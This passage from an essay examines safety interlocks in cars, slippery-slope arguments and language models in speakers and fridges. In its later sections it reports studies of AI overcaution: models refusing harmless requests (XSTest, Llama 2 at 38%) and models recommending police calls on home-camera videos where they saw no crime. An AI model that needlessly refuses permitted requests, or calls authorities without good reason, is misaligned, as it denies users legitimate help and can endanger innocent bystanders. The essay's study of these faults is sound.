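
This override probably leads to more deaths. Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated in 2005 that if every vehicle in Britain had a simple system that made speeding impossible, injury accidents would fall by 20% and fatal accidents by 37%. They expected roughly half that reduction from systems that drivers could ignore or turn off. These were predictions, but the smaller benefit is unsurprising, since the drivers who most want to speed have the most reason to override the system.

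An error in a speed warning system does little damage. If the camera picks up a 30 sign from a side road, the driver puts up with a few seconds of beeping and carries on. The same error in a compulsory limiter could leave him doing 30 in the fast lane of a motorway.

The EU has been more cautious about alcohol. New cars must have a standard interface that makes an interlock easy to connect, but they don't have to have the interlock itself. National authorities and employers can still decide who needs one.

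### The American mandate for impairment detection

The United States adopted a more ambitious policy in November 2021, when Congress directed NHTSA to issue a rule within three years requiring new passenger cars to detect impaired drivers and to "prevent or limit" their driving. Detection must be passive, so the driver doesn't have to blow into anything. A car could comply by recognising signs of impairment in how someone drives, detecting a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or both.

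NHTSA missed the deadline. Its February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gives no date for a rule and states that no product on the market detects drunk drivers both passively and accurately. A research partnership has been developing breath and touch sensors since 2008, but they still aren't ready for cars sold to the public. Most camera systems look for drowsiness or inattention.

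In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes in which at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an estimate that the mandate would save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully implemented. That would be most of those deaths, so the estimate presumably assumes that nearly every car has a working detector, which would take many years.

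The difficulty is that most drivers are sober. Suppose a detector is right 99.9% of the time about sober and drunk drivers alike. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year. These come from different years and are rough, but they give:

sober drivers stopped = (227 billion − 127 million) × 0.001 ≈ 227 million

drunk drivers stopped = 127 million × 0.999 ≈ 127 million

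Nearly two out of three drivers the system stopped would be sober. NHTSA says, more mildly, that such a detector could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes a year, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at the lower figure. It knows of no technology that claims to come close to 99.9%.

Timing also matters. A car that won't start because it detects an impaired driver is inconvenient, but one that detects impairment mid-journey and stops in a traffic lane may cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

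Opponents call the law a "kill switch" mandate. The Associated Press' *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?* reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the law's funding. Roy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) proposed repealing the law in April, and Burlison (2026) proposed the same in May as an amendment to another bill. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny money for the rule and let the transport secretary study the technology instead, which MADD called a vote to defund the law. The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a critical column from late October, reports that NHTSA still hasn't formally proposed a rule, so no car has to have the device yet, nearly five years after Congress ordered it.

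The delay alone is weak evidence that the public has rejected it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*, between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules. By 2022 the agency had issued six, all late.

### A woman who has to drive away

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman fleeing a violent partner whose car won't start because its breathalyser detects that she has been drinking. They ask how engineers should program such a device. A strict rule forbids drunk driving, while a concern for consequences might favour letting her go, unless she then hit someone else. They present this as a problem for machines meant to prevent immoral use, because the right thing to do depends on context that the machine may not recognise.

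But the breathalyser in the story traps her because it applies a fixed rule without considering the context. The example therefore counts more directly against built-in safety features, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer to moral reasoning. A machine that could weigh her reasons might get the answer right.

A breathalyser ignition lock is stricter than the law it enforces. English courts accept duress of circumstances as a defence to drunk driving. In *DPP v Bell* (1992) the defence succeeded for a man who had been drinking, drove off in fear of people who were chasing him, and stopped a short distance down the road. In *DPP v Jones* (1990) it failed for a man who drove all the way home without checking whether anyone was still following. A court can distinguish the two cases afterwards, but the lock would have kept both men from starting their cars.

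The simplest remedy is an override. She presses a button and the car starts, but any drunk driver could press it too, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how many of the claims are genuine. Let g be the proportion of genuine claims, d the chance that someone with a genuine claim will die if the car doesn't start, and r the chance that a drunk journey kills someone. Counting only deaths, the override saves more lives than it costs if

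g × d > r

r is about one in 10,000, based on NHTSA's figures of 12,429 deaths and 127 million episodes. If d were, for illustration, one in 500, at least one claim in twenty would have to be genuine. If pressing the button had no consequences, the share of genuine claims would probably fall below that, because people would press it to drive home from the pub. A button that alerts the police, limits the car to a low speed and leaves a record for a court to review would discourage most of them. It might also discourage some women who have reason to fear the police, so an alert to a domestic violence service might be better.

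A human on call could hear the driver's explanation and use judgment, but calling would delay her, and she may have no signal or be unable to speak. This service would be practical for convicted drivers, who are few, but much less so if every car had a detector. If sober drivers made 227 million calls a year, operators would have to answer more than 600,000 a day in addition to the genuine emergencies.

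A car that could reason morally would avoid the delay, but it would still need the facts. A microphone might pick up shouting without revealing who was attacking whom. If the man got into his own car to follow her, he could tell it that he was the one in danger. A car that recorded arguments at home or its owner's movements could also help a violent partner find her. Legislators have noticed this danger. Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote* lists connected-vehicle privacy for survivors among the major initiatives in a general motor vehicle bill.

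Without an interlock she drives away, and so does every other drunk driver. Not requiring one may well be the best policy for people who have never driven drunk, since an interlock would prevent little harm and could trap them in an emergency. It is a poor policy for repeat offenders, given the results in Maryland.

Letting convicted drivers override the car, with a later review, seems best. The driver decides at the time, and people who can find out what happened judge the decision afterwards. This supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins's conclusion that the car doesn't need moral reasoning, although their own example also shows that safe design can fail badly if the driver can't override it. Moral reasoning would be worth adding only if the car could separate genuine emergencies from false ones much better than the threat of a review does, and nobody has shown that it could.

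### What makes an enforced norm acceptable

The table compares the four devices. Four cases are too few to show how much each feature matters, but they rule out some simple explanations.

| | Seat-belt interlock | Alcohol interlock | EU speed assistance | US impairment detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly protects | The wearer | Others and the driver | Others and the driver | Others and the driver |
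| Override | One start, from under the bonnet | Usually none | Pedal or switch | Undecided |
| Authorised by | A safety agency | Legislatures, then a court or licensing authority | The European Parliament and Council | Congress |
| Result of an error | Car won't start | Car won't start | Needless warning or slowing | Car won't start, or slows |
| Data | None | Test results go to the authorities | Can stay in the car | Undecided |
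| Outcome | Congress banned the requirement | In regular use | Compulsory in new cars | No rule yet |

A device is easier to justify when it prevents harm to others, since a drunk driver has no right to endanger pedestrians. But preventing such harm isn't enough to win wide acceptance. The alcohol interlock and the American mandate target the same harm, yet only the mandate is widely contested. It isn't strictly necessary either, since seat-belt laws succeeded even though they mainly protect the wearer.

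Reliability explains part of the difference between the two alcohol devices. A detector's mistakes depend on its users as well as its technology. If repeat offenders were drunk on one trip in twenty, a device with the same 99.9% accuracy would stop drivers of whom about 98% were drunk, compared with 36% of those stopped in the general population. A conviction therefore gives a court a reason to fit the device as well as the authority to do so.

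An override makes a device's errors less harmful, and it matters most when the device works against what its user wants at that moment. Automatic emergency braking doesn't wait for the driver's approval, yet it is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, presumably because drivers don't want to hit the car in front. Even so, they expect it to be accurate. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truckers complained of overpass shadows triggering the brakes, and that NHTSA has postponed stricter braking standards for most new cars from 2029 to 2031 because the technology hasn't improved as fast as the agency expected.

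People also worry about who will see the data. MADD stresses that the American mandate doesn't authorise tracking, remote shutdown or the sharing of drivers' data, and The Blaze concedes that it gives the government no remote control. But a carmaker doesn't necessarily need authorisation to sell what its sensors record. Jalopnik's *Sean Duffy Wants To Introduce Freedom Cars To Unshackle Us* reports that manufacturers have sold data to insurers, and that the transport secretary has asked Congress for a right to drive "disconnected and non-automated" cars. A rule that the reading never leaves the car would be a stronger safeguard. The European regulation on speed assistance already has such a rule for systems that monitor drivers for drowsiness and distraction.

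A device isn't necessarily acceptable just because people accept it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make this point about phones, whose owners put up with tracking that may still be wrong. People can also reject a device that is worth having. The seat-belt interlock probably saved lives, and a better version might have been worth keeping.

Of this record, public authorisation is the most relevant to Verbeek's proposal. Congress removed one interlock and ordered another kind of device, so voters' representatives rather than engineers made the final decision both times. They may not have considered it closely, though, since the impairment mandate was a small part of a $1 trillion infrastructure law. NHTSA later invited comments and received more than 3,000. That process is closer to what Verbeek has in mind, because someone could use it to raise the case of the woman in the car. But a majority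 can hear about her and still decide that her case is too rare to matter, much as the people who chose Latour's door-closer could have heard about his grandmother and chosen it anyway. An override would help her even if the majority decided against her.

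## Whether moral machines lead to moral appliances in practice

Someone who dislikes moral appliances might predict that moral care robots and driverless cars will lead to them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't make this causal slippery-slope argument, and distinguishing care robots from kettles can't refute it. Companies have now started putting language models into speakers and fridges, which provides some evidence about the prediction. These models do bring moral values into the home, but the values came from chatbots, not from care robots.

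### How one decision makes another more likely

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, counts as a slippery slope any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. Walton finds this definition too minimal, but it does draw attention to what other people will do. A voter who supports A and opposes B may be able to make a sound distinction between them and still lose if most other voters accept B.

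Let A be the sale of moral care robots and B the spread of moral appliances. On Volokh's definition, the risk that A adds is roughly

added risk = [P(B given A) − P(B without A)] × harm done by B

If moral appliances are nearly as likely without care robots as with them, giving up care robots would prevent very little. The strength of the objection also depends on how much harm the appliances would do. If a moral kettle only wastes £20, even a high chance that care robots would lead to such kettles is a weak objection to a robot that could help thousands of patients.

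Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. He lists six ways this could happen but thinks only two are fairly plausible: the government would know from registration which houses to search, and registration may give the police legal grounds to search them. Mechanisms are easy to think of, so each one needs its own evidence.

### Lower costs

Suppose a town is considering street cameras. In Volokh's example, 20% of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of the people in the last two groups think that cameras cost too much. Then

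support for plain cameras = 0.7 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 56%

support for the full system, with no cameras yet = 0.7 × 60% = 42%

support for the full system, once the cameras are up = 60%

If a proposal needs about 55% to pass, the plain cameras pass at first and the full system fails. A few years later the full system passes too, because the town has already paid for the cameras. The people who wanted only plain cameras have then helped bring about the result they liked least, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

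Moral reasoning is software, so its costs could fall in the same way. Suppose a company spends £20 million on a moral reasoning program and sells 10,000 care robots, so that the program costs £2,000 per robot. A fridge manufacturer could never recover that much from its customers, but it might license the finished program for £2 a fridge. It would also avoid the cost of early mistakes, which Volokh treats as a separate obstacle to new projects, because hospitals would already have found the worst faults.

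Lower software costs should bring moral reasoning to televisions, robot vacuums and fridges with cameras well before kettles. Each kettle would still need a camera or microphone, which adds to its cost.

The voters in Volokh's account of slippery slopes need a majority to pass a law, but a manufacturer needs only enough customers to make a profit. The first moral fridge is therefore more likely than a law requiring one. It is also less worrying, because everyone else can buy an ordinary fridge. They would lose that choice only if every manufacturer bought the same software, or if someone else, such as a landlord, chose the fridge.

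### Equal treatment and half-measures

A compromise can be unstable when some people like it less than either extreme. Volokh imagines a state without school vouchers that is considering them for secular private schools only. Half the voters would choose vouchers for all private schools, including religious ones, over no vouchers, which is not enough to pass. Secular-only vouchers pass with 60%. Then 20% of voters, who would have preferred no vouchers, decide that excluding religious schools is unfair discrimination. They join the voters who prefer full vouchers to secular-only ones, and full vouchers pass with 60%.

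People who use machines have a claim to equal treatment, even if kettles don't. If a hospital's robots respected a patient's refusal of treatment and the cheaper machines in a care home didn't, the residents' families could reasonably complain. Judges might also start to expect more of manufacturers. Once some home devices could recognise that their owner had collapsed, a family might sue the maker of another device that had the same camera but did nothing. These arguments support extending moral reasoning to machines with similar jobs, but not to kettles, since nobody is wronged by having a kettle that only boils water.

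Half-measures can also fail because people get round them. In Volokh's example, some voters would prefer to keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned, they want the police to enforce the ban strictly because they think an unenforced law breeds contempt for law in general. Similarly, a man who gets round his moral toaster by using the grill may decide that the grill and the microwave should refuse too. But he seems more likely to replace the toaster.

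Regulators might extend moral reasoning to more machines simply to avoid a complicated rule. Volokh notes that such rules are hard to apply, and that the US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test for obscenity so hard to use. An agency that had to decide which machines need moral judgment would face a similar difficulty, since the philosophers' criteria rank the same devices differently. It might give up and make one rule for every connected device, or it might just as easily make no rule for any of them.

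### Changed attitudes

Volokh's other main group of mechanisms works by changing what people think. Most people don't have time to study whether the drug peyote is dangerous. They know that it is illegal, assume that legislators consulted experts, and conclude that it is probably dangerous. Volokh calls this the "is-ought heuristic". It isn't foolish, but it means that passing one law can win support for the next.

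He expects the effect to be strongest where people have no firm opinions, where they trust the institution that made the decision, and where the subject seems to call for expertise. Hardly anyone has a firm opinion about ethics software in fridges, and the subject sounds technical. Trust is more doubtful, because people might accept a health service's judgment that a care robot needs moral reasoning but have less reason to accept a fridge manufacturer's.

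People's inferences also depend on the justification they remember. A city may install red-light cameras on the narrow grounds that it is allowed to film people who are breaking the law. Years later, residents may remember only that the city is allowed to film the streets. Similarly, a hospital might buy moral robots because the robots make choices about dependent patients, but the public might remember only that dangerous machines need ethics, which would also apply to kettles. The principle that van Wynsberghe and Robbins attack could realistically spread this way, even if no machine ethicist defends it.

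A first step can also make the next one look moderate. Volokh makes this point in *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, a version of his article on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Before a state bans any handguns, a ban on all of them looks extreme. After it has banned small, cheap ones, a ban on all handguns falls between the existing law and a ban on every firearm. A moral fridge may seem eccentric today but look moderate once care robots have moral reasoning and enthusiasts want it in doorknobs.

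Volokh adds that a first step can make the next one less likely. If a care robot refused a dying man his last glass of wine and newspapers reported it, fewer people would want a fridge that did the same. Americans reacted this way to the seat-belt interlock.

He also describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a useful first step only because they fear a later one. A guarantee against the later step can free them to accept the first. His example is a constitutional right to own guns, which might make some gun owners more willing to accept registration. For household machines, the guarantee could be a rule that every appliance must work with its moral functions switched off. Someone who worried about bossy appliances could then support moral care robots with less anxiety.

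### Experiments on slippery slopes

Volokh's voting figures are all invented. Psychologists have tested the narrower question of whether accepting one case changes how people classify the next. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, define a slippery slope more strictly than Volokh does, requiring that people come to see the bad outcome as acceptable. By their definition, it is a slippery slope argument to say that legalizing cannabis would soften attitudes to cocaine until cocaine became legal too, but only an argument from bad consequences to say that legalizing cannabis would cause lung disease.

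Their first experiment tested whether people can tell strong slope arguments from weak ones. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University each read four arguments, about identity cards, a shop's newspaper deliveries, voluntary euthanasia and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs, and rated how convincing each was from 0 to 10. The experimenters varied how likely the feared outcome seemed and how bad it was. In one version of the euthanasia argument, for example, the British Medical Association warned that doctors would find it hard to write clear guidelines, and the feared result was "medical murder". In a milder version, most patients were unconcerned, and the feared result was that some would feel their lives were less worthwhile.

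The students found an argument more convincing when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse. This pattern is consistent with decision theory and counts against the view that slippery-slope arguments fool everyone equally. The finding suggests that a warning about moral kettles should persuade few people, because the outcome is unlikely and mild.

The second experiment tested for the slope itself. Another 60 students read about an imaginary Finnish policy that forbids building in places with an unusually high number of large animal species. The government had already protected places with 224 and 259 species and refused to protect places with 114 and 149. The question was what to do about a place with 179.

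Half the students learned of an additional place with 194 species, and the other half learned of one with 218. In each half, 15 students were told that the government had protected the additional place, and then decided whether to protect the place with 179 species. Eleven of the 15 chose to protect it when the additional place had 194 species, and none did when it had 218.

The nearest unprotected place had 149 species, 30 fewer than 179. A protected place with 194 species is only 15 away, so 179 now looks more like the protected places, but one with 218 is 39 away, so 179 still looks more like the unprotected ones.

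The other 30 students rated a slippery-slope argument that used the same numbers. In it, a housing association didn't mind protecting the extra place, but warned that this would lead the government to protect the place with 179 species as well. The students rated the argument 4 on average when the extra place had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218, so they found it more convincing when the slope really was more slippery.

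Corner's doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (2008), adds a test of whether the same person will change their mind. Forty students learned that the government had protected a place with 218 species, and most of them would not protect one with 179. After they learned that it had also protected a place with 194, half of them would protect the place with 179, and nobody switched from yes to no. The slippery slope therefore affected some people but not others, which in politics may be enough to change a decision.

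Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, report three experiments in which people were generally more likely to put the two ends of a slope in one category, and found the argument stronger, when the ends were more similar. People's confidence in their own classifications also predicted how strong they thought the argument was. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, cite work by Haigh and colleagues showing that people's judgment of a slope argument also depends on who is making it.

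These experiments show that a boundary can move, but they are only loosely comparable to the case of moral appliances. The Finnish places differed in one number, whereas a care robot and a kettle differ in what they can detect, what they can do and whom they serve. A kettle is so unlike a care robot that accepting the robot should hardly affect anyone's view of the kettle. A chain of intermediate cases might affect it, such as one from a care robot to a robot vacuum that summons help, then to a fridge that detects that its owner has stopped eating. Nobody seems to have tested this with machines.

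The students were also guessing at a rule someone else had made. If the government protects a place with 194 species, it is reasonable to treat that as evidence of where it draws the line. This reasoning is close to Volokh's is-ought heuristic. It is less clear that people would change their own views about what a fridge ought to do because a manufacturer had decided otherwise.

### Language models in speakers and fridges

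Since Alan Winfield wrote in 2019 that explicit ethical agents existed only in laboratories, companies have put general language models into household products. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of its voice assistant that uses Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. That summer Google announced that its Gemini models would replace the older assistant on its speakers and displays. In December 2025 Samsung announced a fridge with a camera system that uses Gemini to recognise food.

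The companies that develop these models train them to weigh moral considerations. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle, and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers against such principles, and further training rewards the kind of answer it preferred. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and leaves Claude to judge how they apply.

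Developers first gave models values because they wanted chatbots that would refuse to help with a poisoning and would respond decently to someone in despair. Appliance manufacturers wanted speakers that could follow a conversation and cameras that could tell yoghurt from cream cheese, and they bought a general model to get these abilities. The model's values came with it, so no manufacturer had to decide that a fridge should be moral.

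This is an extreme form of Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, because moral reasoning costs the manufacturer nothing extra and removing it would take additional work. But the first step was the chatbot, and the same models would have reached the same speakers and fridges even if nobody had ever proposed a moral care robot. P(B given A) and P(B without A) in the formula above are then almost equal, so the spread of language models is no argument against building moral care robots.

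### Whether a language model is an explicit ethical agent

When someone asks a language model whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth, it seems to reason like an explicit ethical agent. It can weigh honesty, kindness and the friend's interests, and give different advice if the friend is ill. It also does fairly well on Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' behavioural test, since a theory of what is ethical often predicts its answers and nobody can guarantee that they will always be good.

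The main reason for doubt is that a model may cite moral considerations that have little effect on its choice. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to people. The models had a stronger preference for inaction than the people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so the experimenters could reverse a model's advice by rewording the question. Someone weighing the considerations would give the same advice either way. But people are also sensitive to wording, and nobody concludes from this that they don't reason morally at all. The models in the study dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

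Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) designed a test called MoReBench to examine how models reason about moral questions. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios, and experts listed what good reasoning about each one should include or avoid. A model's results on mathematics and programming tests did not predict its results on MoReBench. This suggests that companies can't assume moral reasoning will improve as models get better at other things.

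Winfield sets a different requirement. In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, he explains that he thinks ethical behaviour requires an agent to have an internal model of itself and others, and to predict the consequences of their actions. His own robots simulate their possible actions before choosing one. A language model can describe the likely consequences of an action, but researchers dispute whether it has the kind of internal model Winfield means. They have disagreed about such cases for years. According to *Moral Toasters and an Internet of Ethical Things*, many of them will say that their own system is an explicit ethical agent, while others reject the claim.

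On the definition used here, a language model reasonably counts as an explicit ethical agent when it gives moral advice or refuses a request on moral grounds. An appliance containing one is not necessarily an explicit ethical agent, because that depends on which decisions the manufacturer leaves to the model. A fridge that uses Gemini only to recognise a lettuce does no moral reasoning, even though the same model could discuss euthanasia. A speaker that talks to children and can unlock the front door is a much better candidate.

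### Needless refusals and calls to the police

A machine with moral values can misapply them. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured one form of this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. A kitchen assistant with the same fault might refuse to explain how to kill yeast or butcher a chicken.

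Developers have since reduced the problem a great deal. Anthropic reported that its 2025 models refused well below 1% of harmless requests. These figures come from the company's own tests, which use different questions, so they are not directly comparable with the 38%. Even a low rate adds up in a device that people use all day. If a speaker wrongly refused one request in 500 and a family made 20 requests a day, it would refuse them about once every 25 days, which would be annoying but hardly disastrous.

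Interfering without good reason is more serious. Shomik Jain, Dana Calacci and Ashia Wilson (2024) showed GPT-4, Gemini and Claude videos from Amazon's Ring home security cameras and asked whether a crime was taking place and whether to call the police. About 39% of the videos showed a crime. The models nearly always answered that there was none or that they couldn't tell, yet they recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the videos. Some models were also less likely to recommend it in majority-white neighbourhoods, after the researchers had allowed for other factors.

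A person who saw no crime would not normally call the police, so the models' recommendations did not fit their own descriptions. The makers of these early models have replaced them several times, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The study is still useful because it shows a fault that a test of refusals would miss. A security camera that called the police by itself could endanger an innocent visitor who had no say in choosing the camera.

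Both faults are easier to prevent in an appliance than in a chatbot. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, may have no idea what move it will make next, and that this is harmless because it can only place stones on a board. A manufacturer can restrict a fridge's model to recognising food, and can make a camera alert its owner instead of the police. But a speaker that answers questions about anything is useful because it isn't restricted in this way.

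### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued in 2018 that companies should stop developing artificial moral agents for sale until machine ethicists had given good reasons for building them. They objected partly to the word "moral", which they think encourages buyers to believe that a robot cares about them or has feelings. This may increase profits, but it draws people into a one-sided and deceptive relationship. Using a phrase from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, they call the word a "linguistic 'trojan horse'" because it brings in many human concepts that don't belong in a description of a computer.

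Kasenberg, who supports the proposal despite disagreeing with many of the arguments for it, wrote that his field had perhaps not completely solved any of its problems, or even identified them all. He therefore thought it would be irresponsible to sell a product while claiming otherwise. He wanted the research to continue but didn't want companies to fool people into thinking that ethical AI would arrive soon.

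Critics of the moratorium reply that it would stop adults from buying something they want, for their own protection. If the danger is misleading advertisements, regulating the advertisements would address it and leave people free to buy the machine. Many people also stake their happiness on philosophically naive self-help books, and nobody proposes to ban those. Critics also doubt that people would stop thinking for themselves, because they could argue with a machine that explains its reasoning. The public doesn't simply accept what philosophy professors say about ethics, even if the professors are better at it.

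These are good objections to a ban that aims only to protect buyers. They are weaker when a machine affects someone who didn't buy it, like the visitor in front of the security camera, who isn't helped by an honest label on the box. It would be better to limit what such a camera may do without its owner's approval, which would not require banning moral reasoning.

If Winfield was right that no explicit ethical agent had left the laboratory, the moratorium would also have had little to stop when it was proposed. It could still have been useful, because a product is usually easier to restrict before companies have invested in it and customers rely on it, as Volokh's cameras illustrate. By 2019, Ben Byford had written in the joint reply that "the ship has already sailed" on keeping AI out of ethical decisions.

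Whether the proposal has come too late depends on what it forbids. If it forbids selling machines that can reason about right and wrong, governments would now have to withdraw most voice assistants and chatbots from sale. Hardly anyone would accept that, and it would remove many useful abilities to get rid of one. If it forbids selling machines that claim to be moral, most of these products would comply, since companies advertise a speaker as helpful and a fridge as clever. But the worry about deception would remain, because a friendly voice that remembers a lonely man's birthday can persuade him that it cares even if nobody calls it moral.

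A narrower version of Kasenberg's position is still workable. A company that advertises that its care robot can respect patients' wishes could be required to publish tests of how often it does so, including how often it refuses or interferes without good reason. A company that sells a fridge without making such a claim would not have to publish these tests, though it would still have to show that the fridge was safe.
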